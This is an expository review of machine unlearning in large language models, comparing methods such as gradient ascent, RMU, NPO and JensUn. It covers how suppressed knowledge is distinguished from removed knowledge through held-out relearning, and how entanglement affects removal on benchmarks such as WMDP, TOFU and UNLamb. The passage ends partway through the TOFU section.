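# Why some knowledge can be cut from a language model cleanly and other knowledge grows back

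## What it means to remove knowledge from a model, and how removal is measured

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. The models here are large language models, neural networks that pick up facts and skills by learning to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in unlearning to the European Union's data protection regulation, a privacy law that lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Copyright holders now want something similar for books and images, and safety researchers want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

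Researchers have tried to remove from language models their knowledge of single dates, invented people, virology and hacking, and their ability to reason about what other people believe. Some of these stay gone, some return after a little further training, and some cannot be removed without losing other abilities. A common explanation is entanglement, which roughly means that the unwanted knowledge is bound up with knowledge the model should keep. The idea is plausible but hard to pin down, and testing it requires care about what a model stores, what removal methods do to it, and what would count as evidence that something has gone.

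### How a model holds a fact

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors at a given layer are called hidden states, or activations, and they depend on the text. The model computes each layer's hidden states from the previous layer's using its weights, or parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that stay the same from text to text. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well.

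Most factual recall seems to run through one kind of component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to a switchboard. One set of weights maps the incoming vector to a larger number of dimensions, a filter lets some of them through, and a second set of weights maps the result back to the original size. Facts are stored in the connections this creates between input features and output features.

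Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, put this in a form one can calculate with. A fact is a pair of vectors: a key k, standing for something like "the capital of France", and a value v, standing for the answer. The simplest memory for many such pairs is a single grid of numbers, a matrix, built by multiplying each value with its key and adding everything up:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

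Multiplying W by a key gives that key's value, plus interference from every other fact whose key points in a similar direction. Garcia and colleagues call this interference cross-talk. Real MLPs are not linear, but Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an MLP is equivalent to a memory of this general type, with a more complex measure of similarity between keys than the dot product.

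Deleting a single fact from W is difficult because every number in W is a sum to which all the facts can contribute, and no row or column is reserved for France. To delete a fact from a database, one finds its record and erases it, but Bogen and colleagues stress that a model's parameters contain no such record.

Going back to the training text is of limited help in removing knowledge. Someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song rarely knows which copies, quotations and near-duplicates in a corpus of a trillion tokens the model learned the words from. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) compared ways of choosing the texts to use for unlearning. Simple word and phrase matching often led to weak results. A selection method designed with the evaluation in mind stopped the model's recitation almost completely, but it also damaged content nobody had asked to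 remove.

### Suppression and removal

Unlearning removes knowledge if the model no longer stores it, and only suppresses it if the model still stores it but no longer expresses it. The two can look identical when the model is questioned, since it fails to answer in both cases.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal a strict meaning. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine two worlds, one for each year, and a model trained in each. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the two resulting sets of weights differ only by the accidents of training, and no examination of them could reveal which world they came from. With θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the true answer, the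 condition is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can check this condition directly on a large model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle grade between suppression and true forgetting, in which unlearning has weakened the knowledge inside the model but it can still be partly recovered. The same survey places most methods that adjust weights along a gradient at the suppression end. A claim that knowledge has been removed therefore needs its own evidence, and a model's refusal to answer is very poor evidence of removal.

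### How researchers take knowledge out

Nearly every method starts from two collections of text or questions, a forget set with the content to remove and a retain set with content to keep.

The most direct approach runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next word a low probability. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead, so that the model becomes worse at predicting those texts. Because this alone tends to wreck the model, researchers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. Deeb and Roger write the combined loss as

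L = −L_forget + α · L_retain.

Training minimises L. Because of the minus sign, this raises the forget-set loss, while the second term keeps the retain-set loss low. The weight α sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. When α is zero, the method is plain gradient ascent on the forget-set loss. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes most optimization-based methods as variations on this pattern, some with a third term that penalises moving the weights far from their original values.

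The forget-set loss has no ceiling, so the procedure needs a stopping point. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, stopped soon after the loss exceeded that of a model never trained on the target subject. They reason that beyond that point, a rising loss reflects general damage to the model.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on the hidden states instead of the predicted words. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of proxy questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. On forget-set text, RMU drives the hidden states at one chosen layer towards a random direction u, fixed in advance and scaled up by a factor s. On retain-set text, it holds the hidden states at the same layer close to their original values. With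 h_new and h_old for the hidden states after and before, the loss is

L = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h_new − s·u‖² + α · average over retain-set tokens of ‖h_new − h_old‖².

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so each term measures a squared distance. Later layers then receive large, meaningless vectors whenever the text touches on the forbidden subject, and they have difficulty processing them. In the original version, training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The other layers keep whatever they store about the subject, which is one reason to suspect, before running any test, that the knowledge is suppressed rather than removed. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the choice of layers as a setting to tune, so the change can be limited to a few layers or spread across many.

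*The WMDP Benchmark* reports a finding about RMU that bears on entanglement. RMU worked better when the retain set was general Wikipedia text than when it was text collected from fields close to the hazardous ones, because training on closely related material risked teaching the model the unwanted knowledge again.

Ablation is a cruder technique that switches off or deletes chosen parts of a model to see what the model can no longer do. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form, in which the experimenter sets an activation to zero and records how much the probability of the right answer changes. Ablation is mainly a way to find out which parts matter. It can also remove knowledge, but only if the ablated part holds the target knowledge and little else. Gradient routing tries to create this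 condition in advance by letting chosen texts update only a designated part of the model.

All of these methods change a model after it has been trained. Data filtering instead leaves the chosen material out of the training data, and an unlearned model should behave like a filtered one. Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, so people look for alternatives. Even when the chosen material has had no influence on a model, the model can still know some of what that material would have taught it. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still produce something resembling him, because models generalise from the remaining data.

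### Three outcomes

Removal difficulty is the effort needed to lower performance on the forget set to a stated level. For multiple-choice questions with four options, the natural floor is 25%, the score expected from guessing. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) adopts the usual goal of lowering the WMDP score to about 25% while keeping scores on general-knowledge questions close to their original values.

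The second half of that goal concerns collateral loss, the fall in performance on knowledge or abilities that were meant to stay. It is hard to judge how difficult knowledge is to remove without measuring this loss. Almost any method will make a model fail questions on the forget set if it runs long enough, since a model that produces gibberish also fails those questions. Fair comparisons therefore hold either forgetting or collateral loss fixed and measure the other. Wybitul and colleagues compare models by the damage to retained knowledge at an equal amount of forgetting. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, run each method at many strengths and summarise the trade-off in one number, where 0.5 means that target and retained knowledge decline at the same rate, so the method is not selective.

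A broad test of general knowledge can miss damage to adjacent knowledge, which is harmless knowledge close in subject to the target, such as school biology when the target is virology. When Wybitul and colleagues trained a model to unlearn biology, they left articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science out of both the forget and retain sets. They treated these subjects as the hardest case because they were nearest to the target and no retain-set training protected them.

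Relearning speed is how little further training it takes to restore forget-set performance to a stated level. It is easy to measure but hard to interpret, partly because it depends on the material used for the further training, so speeds from different experiments can't be compared directly. In experiments on invented authors, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that texts similar to the forgotten ones in sentence structure revived forgotten keywords after a few updates, in a case where texts on the same topic revived none. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that recovery tended to need fewer examples when the relearning material had the same format as the unlearning material.

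### Why a returning fact proves little, and a held-out one proves more

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical case of knowledge returning after unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered a six-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its forget set from 78.9% to 60.3%, and a single round of training on that set brought it back to 76.9%. Training on a text also teaches that text to a model that has never seen it, so the recovery alone doesn't show that the model had kept the knowledge. The paper's stronger evidence that the knowledge remained is that the model's internal representations had hardly changed.

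Relearning speed is hard to use as a test of whether a fact is hidden or missing. A model that still stores the fact should recover it faster, but Deeb and Roger object that there is no reliable baseline for how many training steps would distinguish the two cases. Some methods also slow down further training without removing anything.

Their alternative is to test facts that the further training leaves out. The experimenter takes a collection of facts none of which helps in guessing another, unlearns all of them, and splits them at random into a set T and a set V. Then the model trains on T alone, and answers questions about V. Nothing in T reveals the answers in V, so if accuracy on V rises back towards its old level, the information must have come from the weights. Held-out recovery is the return of removed facts that were not in the further training, and it is a sign that the model still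 stored them. Deeb and Roger express it as a rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same training.

Two checks support the logic. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen their randomly generated birthdays and trained it on part of the list. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, not far above guessing. They also taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and ran the unlearning on the second half, so they knew the birthdays were still stored. Accuracy on the forget set dropped to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%.

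The test is reliable only to the extent that learning some of its facts doesn't help a model guess the others. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on some of the questions in TOFU, a widely used set of questions about made-up authors. Its accuracy rose on questions about different authors, even though Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed and could not have known about them. Patterns in how the questions were written had helped it answer. A result on V therefore needs to be compared with that of a control model that never learned the facts.

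A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one. If a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, training on T may recover nothing in V even though everything is still stored. Held-out recovery is also much less useful for knowledge that does not divide into independent facts. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where teaching one half of the skill also helps with the other half. Reasoning about other minds is similarly hard to divide.

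### Four senses of entanglement

Entanglement is the degree to which target and retained knowledge share something. Researchers disagree, often without saying so, about what that something is.

The knowledge to be removed may be a region of the space of hidden states. Wybitul and colleagues feed a model texts from two subjects, average the final layer's hidden states over each text, and compare the two clouds of points. One of their scores compares the spread within each cloud to the distance between them, and heavily overlapping clouds count as entangled. Holding the data and the unlearning method fixed, they found that under two methods their least entangled models lost about a quarter as much of the knowledge meant to be kept as more entangled ones did. Under a third method, the least entangled models lost somewhat less than the more entangled ones. They note that their training procedure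 may have changed other properties of the models along with entanglement.

Others use "entanglement" to mean shared parameters or circuits. A circuit is the set of connections inside a network that produces a particular answer. Cheng and colleagues score each item by whether its circuit resembles those of items that proved easy or hard to unlearn. Forget sets chosen for high scores were harder to unlearn, by an average of 14.1 points across four methods, and unlearning them removed more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. The researchers interpret this as a sign of entanglement, but the evidence is indirect because the score measures resemblance to known hard cases, not how much of a circuit the target shares with anything else.

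Facts can also be entangled with each other regardless of how the network represents them. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) treats knowledge as statements connected by rules, so a removed statement may still follow from those that remain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives a real example. After unlearning, a model's confidence that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto was much lower. The model still retained the facts that the firm is known for its link with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. A second model, acting as judge, inferred the missing fact from these two. Paraphrases and aliases can also allow a removed fact to be recovered, according to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026).

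The last sense concerns training texts. A biography may mention someone's parents, birthplace and job in the same paragraph, while a removal request may cover only the parents. Wu and colleagues trained models on invented biographies and found that their trade-off score was mostly close to 0.5, which means that wanted and unwanted facts disappeared together. Removal was more selective when the forget set covered whole people or when each fact had its own sentence.

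Facts can be entangled in one of these senses but not in another. A person's birthplace and occupation may appear in the same paragraph without being logically connected, and two facts that jointly imply a third may come from texts written decades apart. A finding about one kind of entanglement may therefore not hold for the others.

### An illustration with two facts

The arithmetic below illustrates this intuition using the linear memory from earlier, which is a toy model, so it is not evidence about any language model.

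Suppose the memory holds two facts, W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ, with keys of length 1 whose dot product is c. The keys are at right angles when c = 0 and become nearly identical as c approaches 1. We can remove the first fact by projecting out its key, which means subtracting from every query its component along k₁ before the lookup. A query with k₁ then returns nothing.

A query with k₂ also loses its part along k₁, which leaves k₂ − c·k₁. The first fact then contributes v₁ times (c − c), which is zero, and the second contributes v₂ times (1 − c²). The second value therefore shrinks by a fraction c², which is 0% at c = 0, 25% at c = 0.5 and 81% at c = 0.9.

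The shrunken value still points in the right direction, so a perfect lookup would still find the right answer. But lookups inside a real model are noisy. When Garcia and colleagues placed a fact-storing MLP inside a small transformer, recall became reliable only once the right answer outscored the others by a clear margin, and shrinking a value reduces that margin.

The damage also depends on the method. Someone who knew v₁ and k₁ exactly could subtract v₁k₁ᵀ from the matrix and leave the second fact unharmed at any value of c, but a trained network doesn't provide a record of those vectors.

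### The hypothesis

The toy example covers only collateral loss. The argument is looser for the other two outcomes, how hard the knowledge is to remove and how fast it returns. If target and retained knowledge depend on the same weights, training on the retain set will keep undoing the changes that unlearning makes, which should make removal harder. Any shared structure that survives also gives later training something to rebuild from, so the knowledge should return faster.

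At least one result suggests that well-connected facts can be easier to remove. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored facts by the strength of their links to other facts. Models recalled well-connected facts more easily before unlearning, but after a form of gradient ascent, the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive. The proposed explanation is that these facts shared parameters with many others in the forget set, so unlearning changed the same weights repeatedly. Ties among the targets may therefore help removal even if ties to retained knowledge hinder it, and a single entanglement score can easily mix the two kinds of ties.

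The hypothesis being tested is that the more entangled a piece of knowledge is with what the model should keep, the harder it is to remove, the faster it returns, and the more the model loses along with it.

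## Single facts: birthdays, rare facts and famous ones

An isolated date should be the easiest thing to remove from a model. Nothing else depends on the birth year of a randomly invented person, so the entanglement hypothesis predicts a clean removal. The year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain should be harder to remove, because it appears in many texts alongside many other facts. The experiments partly support this, though most of them vary several things at once.

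### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In 2024 Deeb and Roger ran their held-out test on four collections of multiple-choice questions, mainly with Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. The first, Years, covers the dates of major twentieth-century events. The second comes from MMLU, a broad exam in school and professional subjects, which they sorted into categories with little in common. The third is what remained of WMDP after they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, 785 of the original 3,260 questions. The model had learned the material in these three during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The fourth pairs randomly generated names with random years of birth. Deeb and Roger had to teach the model these birthdays by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen material.

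They took five sets of 157 questions from each collection. They made the model unlearn all five, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. They used plain sentences for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the retraining and testing, because a fact removed from the model should be inaccessible in any format.

Deeb and Roger tried RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set) and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on false statements made from the wrong options. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5%.

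Gradient difference and RMU substantially lowered accuracy on the pretrained facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Retraining then returned accuracy on the held-out questions to near its original level. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three pretrained collections.

The 88% recovery rate is a minimum, and it excludes the birthdays. It is also a ratio of two accuracies, both of which include lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% after the retraining and the unlearned model scores 61.6%, a recovery rate of 88%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so 45 of the original model's 70 points reflect knowledge. The unlearned model has 36.6 such points, or 81% as many. The correction is modest, and most of the information was evidently still there.

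The need to preserve other knowledge can't be the main reason these methods failed to remove the facts. Training on the retain set could have protected the target facts by repairing weights that both kinds of fact use, so Deeb and Roger tested stronger unlearning. On the Years questions, they pushed RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the forgotten dates. Recovery often remained possible even when they dropped the retain-set term from the loss.

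### Why unrelated facts return together

In the MMLU test, the retraining questions and the held-out questions came from different subjects, yet training on some categories brought back knowledge in another. Practising a question about electrical instruments cannot teach a model anything about political leaders, so the retraining must have changed something that the facts had in common besides their content.

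According to Deeb and Roger, unlearning had reduced the model's general tendency to give this kind of answer, and retraining restored it. They distinguish coarse hiding, where a model withholds all birthdays, from fine-grained hiding, where it withholds only certain people's. Retraining should undo coarse hiding more easily. But retraining also worked in their experiment with birthdays stored in frozen layers, where the training had encouraged the model to hide only some people's birthdays.

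On this account, the facts return together because the same procedure suppressed them together. RMU, for example, uses the same random direction for all forget-set text. Such a change can block hundreds of facts at once, and reversing it can restore them all.

This makes relearning speed harder to use as evidence of entanglement. Two facts may return together even if they share no logical link or training text and neither is entangled with retained knowledge. How fast they return may depend more on how the unlearning method hid them than on how the model originally stored them.

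### Birthdays behave differently

With the invented birthdays, Deeb and Roger again found a high recovery rate after RMU, but a rate below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

That is roughly what a model with no trace of the birthdays would achieve. The control model, which had never seen them, reached 31.2%, a recovery rate of about 31% if the original model scores close to 100%. Two of the three methods seem either to have removed the birthdays or to have hidden them so well that this test could not recover them.

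An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining seemed to recover the hidden facts. In that version, a few names in the birthday list appeared more than once, with different years. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them with unique names, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though their evidence comes from only one fine-tuned dataset. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) later supported this with a comparison in models that handle both images and text. It matched real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones. During unlearning, the fine-tuned knowledge of the made-up people and places collapsed much faster than the pretrained knowledge of the real ones.

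The paper suggests that fine-tuned facts are relatively isolated, while pretrained facts may be deeply entangled with other useful knowledge. But the two kinds of fact also differ in other ways. Fine-tuned facts are learned more recently and usually in fewer wordings. The paper also notes that many unlearning methods amount to fine-tuning in reverse, so they should be well suited to undoing fine-tuning. A birthday's lack of connections is only one of several possible reasons why it is easy to remove.

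### A method that withstands retraining

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report a much better result for facts from pretraining. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to keep its original probabilities for each next word on the retain set. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

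JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. It can grow without limit, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper bound, so prolonged training with the latter is less likely to ruin the model.

The choice matters most at the start. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of "No idea". The gradient is the push that the loss exerts on the model's output scores. Singh and colleagues show that its total size is

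2(1 − q) under KL, and q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q) under JSD.

Before unlearning, q is tiny. At q = 0.001, the two values are about 2.0 for KL and 0.007 for JSD. The retain-set term has no effect yet, because the model has not moved away from its original behaviour. KL therefore changes the model a lot before the retain-set term starts to counteract it. JSD changes the model slowly at first, so the two terms stay roughly in balance. In the paper's experiments, the KL version lost general quality early and never regained it.

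Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on a new dataset called Less Prominent Facts. They asked each question in 15 paraphrases, both alone and after three unrelated questions with their answers, and another language model judged the replies. A fact counted as forgotten only if every reply was wrong. This scoring raised the measured forget-set accuracy of the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 31% compared with asking each question once, and that of unlearned models by up to 43%. JensUn still reduced forget-set accuracy to zero.

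The forgotten facts also mostly stayed forgotten. Further training on unrelated topics or on the retain set brought back little, and JensUn was the only method they compared that resisted such training. In a harder test, similar to Deeb and Roger's, they retrained the model on part of the forget set, asked it about the rest, and again recovered little or nothing. Storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which can restore knowledge removed by several other methods, also made little difference.

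It is unclear how far this contradicts Deeb and Roger, because the facts are obscure, the model is smaller, and the questions call for free answers. A model that can no longer produce a year unprompted may still assign the right one a slightly higher probability than three alternatives, and a multiple-choice test would detect that. JensUn also trains the model directly to refuse, which can be described as suppression at least as well as removal. Deeb and Roger had tested a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and found that it failed once they searched more widely over training settings. The JensUn result is good evidence that pretrained facts can be made hard to recover, but weaker evidence that they have been removed from the weights.

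Even how much a model appears to forget initially depends heavily on which questions researchers ask. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested models of the same kind that had undergone unlearning on a version of this dataset. They appeared to forget and retain well on the dataset's own evaluation, which tests retention on the training questions. A broader set of questions showed that some models had barely forgotten the target, while others had lost knowledge they were meant to keep. Unlearning on the broader material improved every method tested except RMU.

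### Famous facts and obscure ones

Some real facts appear far more often than others in a model's training data. To test whether this affects unlearning, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built UNLamb, a benchmark described in *The Silence of the Facts*. Its 11,600 questions about real people, places and works are ranked by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They removed either the least popular or the most popular 5%, 10% or 15% of facts from Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The two smaller models had learned the rare facts poorly to begin with, so only the largest gives a useful comparison.

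Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure the share of the correct answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's reply. One of the four methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO), lowers the probability of the old answer relative to the original model. Its updates shrink as that probability approaches zero, which makes it gentler than gradient ascent. The table gives the scores for the eight-billion-parameter model when the forget set was 10% of the facts.

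| | Rare facts removed: target | Rare facts removed: retained | Popular facts removed: target | Popular facts removed: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more damage. The table only partly supports this. Popular facts were harder to remove with gradient difference and RMU, but gradient ascent and NPO, at the same settings, removed popular facts much more thoroughly than rare ones.

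The extra damage in those two cases comes partly from the extra forgetting. For every point NPO took off retained facts, it took 3.9 points off the rare targets and 3.7 off the popular ones, so the damage per point forgotten was almost the same. For gradient ascent the figures were 2.8 and 1.4, so removing popular facts did twice as much damage per point forgotten. These ratios are rough, because damage need not grow in proportion to forgetting, but they suggest that the damage from removing a famous fact depends a good deal on the method.

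The results for Google's Gemma, another seven-billion-parameter model, fit the conclusion better. Gradient ascent lowered its score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. Trying to remove the popular facts did no measurable harm to the retained ones.

In UNLamb, the comparison between rare and popular facts is also a comparison between newly taught and long-established knowledge, the same difference that separated the invented birthdays from the historical dates. Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the whole collection before unlearning anything. Before fine-tuning, the eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.536 on the most popular 15% of facts and 0.051 on the least popular 15%. It already knew many of the popular facts, but it must have learned much of what it later knew about the rare ones during fine-tuning.

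Removing popular facts by gradient ascent cut the model's score on the retained UNLamb facts by more than half, but lowered its MMLU score only from 0.670 to 0.659. The model had been fine-tuned on the retained facts along with the targets, but not on MMLU, so gradient ascent may mainly have disrupted what the model learned in fine-tuning. MMLU is also multiple-choice, and multiple-choice scores may survive disruption that ruins free answers.

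### The same facts before and after fine-tuning

DUET, a second benchmark from many of the same researchers, partly separates the effect of popularity from the effect of fine-tuning. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Anatomy of Unlearning* (it was called DUAL in an earlier draft). They started with facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept 28,600 for which Llama-3.1-8B could already give approximately correct answers. They then compared unlearning in the released model with unlearning in a copy they had fine-tuned on those facts.

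The main experiments use facts about cities. The table shows the effect of NPO on the rarest or most popular 5%. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct.

| Facts removed | Model | Accuracy on target facts | Accuracy on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Pretrained only | 0.584 → 0.349 | 0.839 → 0.745 |
| Rare | Also fine-tuned | 0.773 → 0.521 | 0.862 → 0.828 |
| Popular | Pretrained only | 0.915 → 0.793 | 0.839 → 0.823 |
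| Popular | Also fine-tuned | 0.862 → 0.276 | 0.862 → 0.683 |

For rare facts, fine-tuning made little difference to how much the model lost, but the fine-tuned copy kept more of its other knowledge. Accuracy on popular facts fell by 12 points in the pretrained model and by 59 in the fine-tuned copy, although both initially answered most questions about them correctly.

The fine-tuned copy had learned these facts twice, first in pretraining and then in question-and-answer form. NPO may have disabled what the model learned from the questions and answers without erasing what it learned in pretraining. The comparison uses answers given immediately after unlearning, so it cannot distinguish removal from suppression. A held-out recovery test on both versions would show whether the popular facts had become easier to remove or only easier to suppress.

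Borisiuk and colleagues also claim that unlearning popular facts can strengthen them in the pretrained model, but the word-overlap scores are poor evidence that the model relearned anything. After NPO, word overlap between its replies and the correct answers rose from 0.766 to 0.922 on popular facts, even though the judge found fewer of the replies correct, as the table shows.

How easily fine-tuned facts can be unlearned also depends on the type of fine-tuning. The main experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With LoRA, NPO lowered the word-overlap score on the forgotten city facts to 0.364. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, NPO at the same learning rate left the score at 0.997. On facts from several subjects, the fully fine-tuned models collapsed under every method tried.

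### Facts that share a passage

Popularity combines several factors, any of which might affect a fact's removal. A famous fact appears more often, in more wordings and next to more facts about other things. Wu and colleagues were able to separate some of these factors in their experiments on invented biographies because they wrote all the texts from which the models learned the facts.

Wu and colleagues' main collection has 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as who someone's father is or where they were born. They taught these facts to three models with between two and eight billion parameters. One version of the training data stated each fact in a single sentence, another stated it in three paraphrases, and a third used passages that gathered many facts about one person, again in three wordings. They then applied unlearning to 100 facts chosen at random.

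They used gradient ascent and a method called task vectors. The latter trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it has thoroughly memorised it, and treats the resulting change in the weights as the direction of that knowledge. It then moves the original model the opposite way:

θ_unlearned = θ − α(θ_overfit − θ),

where θ stands for the original weights and α for the strength of the unlearning.

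As expected, paraphrases improved learning. When Wu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on wordings it had not seen, it gave the right completion an average probability of 0.64 after training on paraphrases and 0.44 after training on single sentences. Unlearning also worked better on the paraphrased facts, so a fact that is learned better can evidently also be removed more cleanly, at least when each sentence states that fact and little else.

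This counts against the simple explanation that famous facts are hard to unlearn because they appear so often in the training data, although three paraphrases are very different from thousands of mentions across the web. Web mentions also place a fact among others, which seems to make it harder to remove on its own, since targeted and retained facts from the same passage tended to disappear together. Llama 3 8B gave the right completion an average probability of 0.43 after learning from passages, almost the same as after learning from single sentences, so stronger initial learning does not explain the difficulty.

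Of the experiments on single facts, this one most clearly supports the entanglement hypothesis, where entanglement means sharing training texts. Some of the effect may be mechanical, because when the forget set reuses the original passages, gradient ascent raises the loss on every fact in them, including those the model should keep. The experiments also tested only facts taught by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues left pretraining to later work because nobody outside the companies knows exactly which passages the public models learned from, and they lacked the resources to train a model from scratch on a large controlled collection.

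### Facts that share neurons

Facts can overlap inside a network even if they never appeared in the same passage. Neurons are small units in a model's MLP layers. Each one adds a fixed vector to the model's running hidden state, multiplied by how active the neuron is (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), looked at both what makes neurons active and what they contribute to the model's output.

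Shone and Dunlap tested their ideas partly by switching neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which helps explain why there is no single place to cut. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers describe facts as distributed but still readable.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrates why removing a single fact can be difficult. It adds the word "John" when the model recalls either the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper or who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. The neuron contributes one concept to two unrelated facts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

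Deleting this neuron to weaken the fact about the program could therefore also weaken the fact about the Gospel. Both facts might well survive, because recall usually draws on many neurons. Suppressing every neuron that contributes to the answer about the program would be more likely to damage the fact about the Gospel.

In UNLamb, Borisiuk and colleagues separately scored retained facts that had the same answer as a removed one, which gives a rough check on whether a shared answer makes a retained fact more vulnerable. The results don't show a consistent effect. When popular facts were removed, retained facts with a shared answer scored 0.834 after NPO, against 0.831 for retained facts overall, and 0.564 after gradient ascent, against 0.409. Retained facts about the same subject as a removed popular fact scored below the overall average after all three methods, at 0.773 for NPO, 0.318 for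 gradient ascent and 0.389 for RMU.

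## Invented people and fictional worlds

People who want a model to forget them usually want it to forget everything about them, from their birthplace to their parents' jobs, and a publisher may want the same for a whole series of novels. Researchers have studied both requests using fiction. TOFU, the set of questions about made-up authors, covers 200 people. A model learns about them in brief fine-tuning, and they have few links to anything else it knows. Harry Potter is close to the opposite case, because a model learns about him during pretraining from the novels, reviews and countless passing references. If removal is hard because of entanglement with retained knowledge, it should be possible to remove the made-up authors cleanly but not Harry Potter.

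### How TOFU tests forgetting

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each invented author, to imitate a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. In a trial run with 50 authors, most birth years fell between 1970 and 1980, and words like "echoes" and "whispers" kept appearing in the book titles. For the final version, the researchers fixed details such as each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

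Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 questions. The overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98. Because the authors are invented, the researchers could also fine-tune a second copy without the questions about the authors to be forgotten. This copy, the retain model, shows how a model behaves if it has never learned about those authors. Making such a copy for knowledge from pretraining would take far more compute.

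The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each question, the test compares the probability of several false answers with that of a correct answer in fresh wording:

truth ratio = average probability of the false answers ÷ probability of the reworded correct answer,

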